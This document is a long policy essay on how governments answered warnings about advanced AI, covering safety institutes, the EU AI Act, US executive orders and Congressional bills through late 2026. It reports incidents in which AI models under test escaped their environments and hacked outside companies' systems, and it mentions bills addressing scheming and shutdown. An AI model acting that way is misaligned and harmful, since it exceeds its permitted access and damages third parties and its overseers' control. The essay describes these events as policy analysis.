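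Supporters who join because of one harm may also want something other than what the organisers want. The policies in Battiston and colleagues' survey included robot taxes, minimum wages and education, which are sensible responses to job losses but don't protect against a rogue system. However, Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched a language model perform the main task of their occupation. This affected the workers' support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for traditional redistribution. A personal threat from AI can therefore influence what people think about governing the technology itself, though regulation to protect jobs might still leave out tests for catastrophic risks.

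Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their case when they call mobilisation over everyday harms necessary. SB 1047 passed both houses of California's legislature, and SB 53 became law, while AI ranked low among voters' concerns. Legislators can respond to experts without a mass movement. But the bills' history partly supports the paper, because SB 53 left out the strictest parts of SB 1047, which is roughly what one would expect if the industry was following the legislation and few voters were.

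The two approaches might then suit different audiences. Experts can warn officials about catastrophe, since officials have time to question them and some duty to plan for unlikely disasters, while public campaigns concentrate on jobs and children. But if voters learn that a campaign about children is really meant to prevent human extinction, they may feel misled, and the critics who accuse the safety camp of caring nothing for present victims would have new evidence. This risk is smaller for organisations that want the protections for children anyway.

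The strategy also takes time, because it needs a public campaign, then a law about present harms, then a second effort to extend that law to dangers most people consider unlikely. There is time for all of this if advanced AI is twenty-five years away, but if it is five years away and each law takes three, the systems would arrive before the second law, with nothing to cover them unless the first law already included the tests and reporting duties needed to guard against catastrophe.

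## How governments have answered warnings about future AI

If officials already took future dangers seriously, advocates would have little need for a mass campaign. Between 2023 and mid-2026, governments founded institutes to study these dangers within months of the first prominent warnings, but they seldom imposed binding duties on AI companies. A sense of distance doesn't fully explain the scarcity of binding duties, because some officials who thought advanced AI was close wanted flexible budgets or fewer rules.

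### What officials think

Researchers have seldom surveyed officials about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected members of American county, city and township governments. ChatGPT was released between the first survey, which had 524 respondents in spring 2022, and the second, which had 504 a year later.

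These officials were concerned about AI's future effects. For the years 2025 to 2050, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 56% expected a higher chance of war between great powers. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, with the largest increase among Republicans, from 43% to 68%.

Over the same year, the share of officials who thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Officials had come to want regulation in general, but a legislature can only pass particular rules, and support for specific policies such as stronger antitrust law or a tax on robots did not change significantly.

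Hatz and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between how harmful officials expected AI to be and whether they wanted the government to regulate it. Party mattered much more. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most harms, but Democrats were more supportive of most of the policies. This casts some doubt on the claim that a sense of distance delays policy, because that claim assumes officials who worry more will regulate more. However, the survey was about surveillance and jobs rather than catastrophe.

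Most of the officials also saw AI as someone else's responsibility, a view that shorter timelines wouldn't necessarily change. In the two surveys together, 57% thought their own government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half felt too poorly informed to make them.

In a small experiment within the surveys, researchers told a random group to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive in 2100, before asking about AI's effect up to that year. The prompt made answers 0.12 points more optimistic on a five-point scale, which was not a statistically significant change. The experiment tested the effect of making a distant year feel personal, not of making dangerous AI feel near.

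In an earlier field experiment, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices and test what gets legislators' attention. Each office received one of six emails, which contained a story, expert information or just background on the think tank, and stressed either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe two of the stories, one about rivalry between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition.

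The researchers counted how many offices clicked on a link, registered for a webinar or attended one. Compared with the background emails, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Emails about ethics drew as much engagement as those about competition. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI responded more, as did those in legislatures with more resources.

Clicking on a link is very different from voting for a bill, and none of the emails were about catastrophe. They were sent in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Still, the results count against the idea that politicians only pay attention to harms with an identifiable victim. A better test would send legislators warnings that differed only in how soon the danger was expected, but nobody seems to have run one.

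Officials may also hear about catastrophe less often than about other aspects of AI. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical framings as especially prominent in American AI policy.

### Summits and safety institutes

Britain responded quickly to the warnings of 2023. It hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in early November, five months after the extinction statement, and founded the AI Safety Institute the same month. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes the institute as the world's first publicly backed body of its kind.

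The institute's original concerns included chemical and biological weapons and humanity losing control of a superintelligent AI, as Meyer (2025) recalls in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. The warnings about future AI are the obvious explanation for why ministers wanted the institute to study superintelligence, since ChatGPT's success could explain only why they wanted an institute for AI.

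In the United States, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) two days before the summit. The first of its eight principles was that AI must be safe and secure, which the White House said would require reliable, standardised tests. Biden also told AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. His administration set up its own AI Safety Institute. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), that body has made voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, mainly for risks involving cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons.

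A minister can set up an institute quickly, without a new law, and companies lose little by cooperating. An institute also produces the evidence that cautious legislators ask for. But neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in its tests. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

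The summits changed more than the institutes did. At Bletchley, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she did not know how close reasoning machines were, noting that some people expected them within five years and others disagreed (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023). She wanted governments to "act fast".

Fifteen months later, in February 2025, von der Leyen told the AI Action Summit in Paris that some people now expected models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She said past summits had laid the groundwork for safety, whereas this one was about action. The predicted dates had moved much closer while safety had moved down the agenda, which is the opposite of what the claim about distance predicts. Britain, which hosted the first summit, declined to sign the Paris declaration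 because it lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*.

### Binding duties in Europe

The European Union is the main exception to the pattern of institutions without rules. Its AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most capable models. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties apply before any harm has happened, because the Act also covers effects that are "reasonably foreseeable".

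Warnings about the future only partly explain this. The Act was already moving through the legislature when ChatGPT came out, so European politicians could add a chapter on powerful models to a bill that was likely to pass anyway. American legislators who wanted similar duties had no such bill to add them to.

When the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act in November 2025, it kept these duties and postponed the high-risk ones, which mostly concern present harms. It did so partly because technical standards were missing, but probably also because of the number of companies affected. The high-risk duties affect a great many European firms, while only a handful of developers, few of them European, make models powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Duties that fall mostly on foreign companies can be politically easy to keep, regardless of how voters see the danger.

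### Studying first and narrowing the subject

Legislators who were not ready to regulate often paid for research instead. Hatz and colleagues found that American state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and enacted 14. Some of the new laws set up working groups to study AI. The countries at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, but no government has to act when a new edition comes out.

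California's expert report led to a law within months, so governments do not always use studies to stall. But a study is more likely to lead to action if someone has promised to act on it.

Other governments narrowed the range of risks they worked on, and Britain's institute is the best-known case. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published on 14 February 2025. Press coverage gave a misleading impression of the change. Meyer's headline was that Britain had dropped its focus on AI safety, but the topics the government said it would not focus on were "bias or freedom of speech".

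The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and gained a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse. Ten days later, in his parliamentary statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that these had always been the team's priorities and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. He added that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this.

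So the renaming removed bias, a present harm, from the institute's remit and kept the future ones. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut out bias. The AI Now Institute saw the new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. The government seems to have kept the risks that involve an attacker, a criminal or a threat to the state, however soon they might arise.

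The White House narrowed its agenda in a way that better fits the usual complaint. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, lists more than two dozen recommendations to Congress. It begins with children, recommending that Congress require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use and require those services to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Other recommendations concern electricity bills and scams against the elderly.

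Only one item deals directly with the dangers of frontier AI. It recommends that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand the most capable models and plan for any concerns. Companies would therefore have a new legal duty to protect teenagers from chatbots, but the response to national threats from rogue or weaponised models would still be limited to planning and consultation.

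The White House also wanted Congress to avoid creating a new body to regulate AI, and to stop states from regulating AI development. This limit on states would probably override most of California's and New York's frontier AI laws, but states could still enforce general laws that protect children. Congress had already failed to pass such a limit in a defence bill in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

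The White House's resistance to regulation was broader than a reluctance to deal with the future, although the contrast between the treatment of children and frontier AI is what one would expect if lawmakers only write rules for harms they can picture. The White House also recommended that states not penalise developers when other people break the law with their models, which would protect companies from liability for fraud as much as for a pandemic.

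### Opposite conclusions from timelines

Vice President JD Vance bluntly dismissed such warnings at the Paris summit in February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He warned that excessive regulation might kill "a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might just want to crush future competitors. If anything, Vance wanted less regulation because he thought AI was about to change so much, and his argument didn't depend on powerful AI being far away. Marcus notes that Vance later mentioned the *AI 2027* scenario by name, so he was also familiar with the case for short timelines.

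Von der Leyen said in May 2025 that when the European Union negotiated its current budget, officials thought AI would not come near human reasoning until about 2050. She said they now expected this "already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

She used this to argue for a more flexible budget, because the Union had committed 90% of its money in advance and nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. She listed AI with storms and floods among the things governments can't schedule, and proposed a fund to invest in technologies including AI. She did not call for new rules on AI, even though she told her audience that it would approach human reasoning within about a year and a half.

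On 10 November, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). The Commission had disclosed that she was relying on Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The scientists called the executives' predictions "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" in their letter, which peberanek reprints in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). They also argued that relying on technology executives could weaken the Commission's ability to regulate their companies (The National, 2025).

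A spokesperson replied that the Commission was only noting that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, not predicting human-level AI the following year (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). This claim is much weaker than von der Leyen's.

The scientists were right that executives who sell AI are unreliable sources on how soon it will arrive, but the prediction has held up better than its sources gave reason to expect. By late 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, so "approach human reasoning" was a fair description of its abilities there, though not yet of its judgement in less clearly defined work.

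Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two critics of the Commission, argue that its AI Continent plan contains the same speculation, since it expects the next generation of models to bring a leap in capabilities. If they are right, talk of imminent AI encouraged European officials to build more of it. *Nature* had predicted this effect in 2023. Nine days after the letter, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so its president's short timeline had plainly not led it to regulate sooner.

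After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, White House advisers concluded that artificial general intelligence was not imminent. Many people had expected a breakthrough but found only a modest improvement. One adviser, Sriram Krishnan, wrote that the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Critics of the AI companies had been calling the idea a distraction for years, but they wanted stricter rules for existing AI, whereas Krishnan worked for an administration that was removing rules.

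Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces David Sacks's post about "Doomer narratives". Sacks said the pessimists had predicted that one leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were developing different strengths. He agreed that AI was still improving strongly.

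This is decent evidence against a single company gaining a runaway lead, but not against several companies building something dangerous at about the same time, and close competition gives each of them a reason to hurry. One disappointing product was far too little to justify Krishnan's "proven wrong", and within eight months the White House was worrying about what a new model could do.

Some industry leaders had also retreated from such talk. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, reports that Altman wrote in January that OpenAI knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but by the summer was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, then later urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

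Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that Altman was avoiding the term to escape regulation. The European scientists made almost the opposite accusation, that executives were talking up powerful AI for profit. A company might do both, with different audiences. But if critics treat both talk and silence as evidence of bad motives, it is hard to learn much from either about what the company believes.

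Vance dismissed safety concerns six months before GPT-5's disappointing release, when the heads of several AI companies were predicting human-level systems within a few years. Longer timelines later gave the administration another argument for a position it already held.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

The administration partly changed its mind in spring 2026. That April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and gave access only to selected organisations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about the model, according to *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (O'Brien, 2026).

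In May, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120, partly on security grounds. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, also reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their models early at the former US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for regulation.

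President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he signed a revised version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Under the order, agencies have 60 days to develop secret tests of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. It also sets up a clearing house where agencies and companies can find and fix software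 flaws together.

This was a real change for an administration that had revoked Biden's order on its first day in office. It was also narrow. A model qualifies by its skill at hacking, so one that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would not count. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the new order a step in the right direction, but worried that vague criteria would let officials punish companies that had quarrelled with the administration, which was then in a legal dispute with Anthropic.

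Mythos is the case from these years that best supports the claim that a sense of distance delays policy. Officials who had ignored warnings about future models acted once a model with dangerous abilities existed, before it had caused a disaster. But Mythos made the danger better documented as well as closer, and it threatened banks and government computers in particular, so any of these could have persuaded them.

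### What the warnings achieved

| Date | Measure | Months after the extinction statement | Duties on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | 5 | Test new models and share the results, until January 2025 |
| November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute | 5 | None |
| August 2025 | EU duties on the most capable models begin | 26 | Binding, with fines |
| March 2026 | White House framework | 34 | None, since it only advises Congress |
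| June 2026 | Trump's executive order | 36 | None, since participation is voluntary |

Governments set up institutions within months of future-focused warnings, but they imposed binding duties rarely and slowly. California's law, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect a year later, are the main additions to the European duties. The dates alone don't show that the warnings caused any of these measures, because ChatGPT alarmed and excited governments in the same months.

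A government body with staff and expertise seems to be harder to get rid of than a presidential order. The Conservatives founded the British institute and Labour kept it. The American one began under Biden and continued testing models under Trump. Both lost the word "safety" from their names but kept doing much of the same work. By contrast, Biden's testing requirement lasted less than fifteen months.

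A sceptic could still call the institutes a substitute for rules, because a government that has founded one can tell worried scientists that it is acting while companies remain free to release what they like. But when Mythos frightened officials in 2026, they had somewhere to send the new models. Without earlier work on tests, even a voluntary scheme would have taken longer to arrange.

### China, lobbying, growth and elections

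**Competition with China** explains the weakness of the June order better than a sense of distance does. By then, the administration thought the danger was present, but it still made participation voluntary. Trump said he rejected the earlier draft because of China. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks had made a more general argument in January, warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. This motive gets stronger as advanced AI gets closer, because an official who expects it next year has more reason to fear coming second. It explains much less about Britain or the European Union, neither of which is close to leading the race.

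Lobbying probably played a part too. Trump reportedly changed his mind in May after calls from technology leaders and from Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The review period fell from a proposed 90 days to 30, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. But the industry was not united against the order, and many of the companies involved, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had planned to send executives to the cancelled ceremony. The callers may also have persuaded Trump by talking about China, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

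**Hopes of economic growth** are the explanation that best fits the British and European cases. Kyle announced the safety institute's new name in a press release with "growth" in its title, and the same day he announced an agreement with Anthropic to use its AI in public services. A minister who expects AI to revive a weak economy has a reason to avoid burdening the companies that make it, especially if he thinks the benefits will come soon.

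**Changes of government** had the most abrupt effect. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, although advanced AI was no further away than before. In the surveys of local officials, party also predicted support for regulation much better than expected harm from AI did.

But elections can't explain why the administration that mocked safety concerns in February 2025 was arranging safety tests by May 2026. Officials had by then seen a model do something dangerous, so we can't tell whether believing that powerful AI was imminent would have been enough to change their policy. A better test would be an official who became convinced of this before seeing any such demonstration. Von der Leyen's budget speech comes close to such a case, and she asked for more freedom to reallocate money.

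## How incidents shrink the distance: Washington after July 2026

If a sense of distance delays policy, an event that removes it should speed policy up. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software for other developers. Washington's response is a rough test of the claim, because politicians who had heard for years that AI might escape control now had a real example.

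### What turns a harm into an agenda item

A focusing event is a visible harm that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who studied hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), described such events as sudden and fairly rare. They do harm or reveal that worse harm is possible, and the harm is concentrated on some place or group. The public hears about them at about the same time as officials, which gives officials little chance to manage the news.

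Birkland found that events matter most when organised groups are ready to use them. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) had explained why. In his account, people notice problems, specialists work out policies, and elections change the political mood, mostly independently of each other. A law becomes possible during a "policy window", a short period when a pressing problem, a finished proposal and a favourable mood coincide. Advocates therefore have to write the proposal before the window opens.

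Policy windows often close before anyone passes a law. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they have only made a gesture. They may try, fail and lose interest, or another event may dominate the news. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public enthusiasm tends to fade once people realise what they would have to give up to solve the problem.

Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, when the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Seventeen months later, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let the states keep their stricter rules. Congress acted much faster after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, passing its first major gun safety law in decades a month later, in June 2022. Many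 earlier shootings had led to no federal law.

An incident makes a danger feel closer, but it also provides evidence, someone to blame and sometimes victims. Faster action after an incident therefore fits the claim that a sense of distance delays policy without proving it. It would be more informative if action did not speed up, or if the people who refused to act gave reasons unrelated to distance.

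### From the July attack to the "hoax" posts

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its own models had hacked three companies during tests. Members of Congress introduced three bills on frontier AI between 21 and 23 July.

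Most people were not yet very alarmed. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) says the prevailing attitude in late July was to treat the incident like "a giant oopsie". Birkland's conditions suggest this was because the damage fell on software companies that most voters had never heard of, even though the attack was sudden and unprecedented and showed that worse was possible.

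In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes him as saying this could happen "in a decade". *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) quotes him as saying "by the end of the decade", which would be three or four years. The difference matters if a warning's force depends on how near the danger is, but little of the argument that followed was about the date. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI causes human extinction above 10%.

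Congress reacted within days. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that dozens of members of both parties were promoting new proposals. On 9 September alone, a Florida Republican called for a special session on AI, a Maryland Democrat called for urgent talks with China, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television that "this is scary stuff".

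On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down. He cited the July attack and AI's growing ability to build better AI. He also described a danger from future AI as very near, writing that he was worried a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed that development should slow.

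President Trump replied on 14 September. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax and compared it to climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He said only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to Business Standard's fuller version of the story, Vice President Vance told reporters the same day that it felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse" when AI companies begged the government to regulate them.

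Other Republican leaders were milder but no more willing to legislate. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, who thought the warnings were overstated and said that companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who was about to retire, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to act first. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the tight schedule and other priorities. The House soon left for a six-week recess that lasted until after the election.

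### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump called in the companies he had just mocked. On 29 September, leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it appears to have no legal force, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes.

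Two months later, the companies agreed to deadlines for their promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. A committee of each board will "aim" to review compliance by the same January date.

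On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order's stated reason is that the old term no longer reflects what the technology can do. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term to Congress, as Gulf News reported in *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. Superintelligence had long been the standard example of a remote and speculative technology. The American government now uses the word for software that people already have, while its president denies that the software could cause a catastrophe.

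On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The charter it adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

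The SI Force imposes no legal duty on AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes its first meeting, where it commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models. One of its four leaders is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and other failures. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, but did not say what would happen to a company that was late. According to the White House, the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. A separate Justice Department task force with a similar name coordinates AI-related prosecutions and lawsuits.

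The administration had considered a stronger measure in July. Lau and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of 17 July, four days before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, that it might create an independent regulator to check the safety of AI models, based on the body that supervises American stockbrokers. Clayton was still comparing AI to finance in October, but no regulator had appeared. The incidents and warnings had led to more meetings and promises, but had not visibly advanced the one proposal that would have given somebody the power to inspect AI models.

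### Bills before and after July

Several of the best-known bills existed in some form before the attack.

| Proposal | First public | What it would do | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Autumn 2025 | Make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before release | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | June 2026, as a draft | Require safety plans, incident reports and outside audits; let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced; a sponsor is revising it |
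| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Make developers keep the ability to shut models down; let the government order a shutdown | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new agency is running | Introduced |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | September 2026 | Have the federal standards agency write guidelines for controlling AI agents | Announced |
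| SAFE AI Act | November 2026 | Require safety plans and incident reports; add fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models | Outline only |

The attack can explain little of the FRONTIER Act's drafting. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act as the part of that draft on overseeing frontier AI. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) carries a time stamp from the morning of 22 July, less than a day after OpenAI came forward. The attack may have hurried the sponsors, but they could not have written a bill like that overnight. Kingdon's theory predicts this, since policy windows benefit people who already have a proposal.

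Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had also started early. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes their 2025 testing bill, which already covered loss of control and "scheming" by AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they pressed for a vote in September, writing that attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. These were presumably other people's doubts, since Hawley and Blumenthal already wanted the bill, but the incidents gave them a better argument for it.

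Some proposals seem to be responses to events. The title of *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, links the Kill Switch Act to the attack. The bill would restore at the federal level the shutdown duty that California dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs of California justified the SAFE AI Act by saying that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She could describe as already happening a version of the dangers that opponents of SB 1047 had been able to compare to science fiction two years earlier.

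Yet by 4 December Congress had passed no binding law on the safety of frontier AI. Eleven bills split off from the June draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was then still waiting for a hearing in a different committee. It had five co-sponsors in July, counting Trahan, and 11 by mid-November, out of 435 House members. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

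Much of the disagreement is about how far a federal law should override state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's original bill would override, for three years, state rules on how companies develop AI, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not agreed. A similar dispute delayed oil-spill legislation before the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

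Supporters of regulation also disagree about how strict to be. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. One policy lawyer quoted in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. On 30 November Amodei proposed going further, possibly with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next one. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts and that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reproduces the exchange).

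Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently. Their bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it partly as AI that can match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and lists prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would punish existing AI for what future AI might do, because the sponsors themselves say that systems already in use have the traits it forbids. Critics of SB 1047 also complained about speculation, but they said the dangerous machines did not exist, while Reason's objection treats only the catastrophe as hypothetical.

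### What voters were worried about

Polls are a poor measure of how far the summer changed public opinion, because the available ones did not ask the same question before and after July. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from early that year in which 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, most Americans already supported banning AI smarter than humans. A majority therefore favored regulation before the attack and the warnings, which may have made people care more about the issue.

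The elections of 3 November are better evidence that AI had become salient. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in an exit poll called these a crucial or major factor. By contrast, people in the five-country survey of 2025 gave AI a low rank.

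The exit-poll result combines AI with data centres, so a voter angry about her electricity bill and a voter afraid of extinction would both count towards the 56%. Voters can also call something a major factor without ranking it above the economy or health care. Rob Wiblin wants strong AI laws and has every reason to play up the result, but in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* he estimates that AI was only about the fourth or fifth most important cause of the vote against Republicans.

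Data centres were the only AI-related subject on which people voted directly, and voters approved about 40 ballot measures to restrict them. Before the election, the Associated Press reported that many voters opposed new data centres and worried about jobs and children's education, while Democratic candidates also talked about electricity bills and inequality. Some people may vote against a data centre because they fear AI in general, and one new member from Michigan campaigned against local data centres and for a pause in AI development. But there is no good evidence that fear of catastrophe decided many votes.

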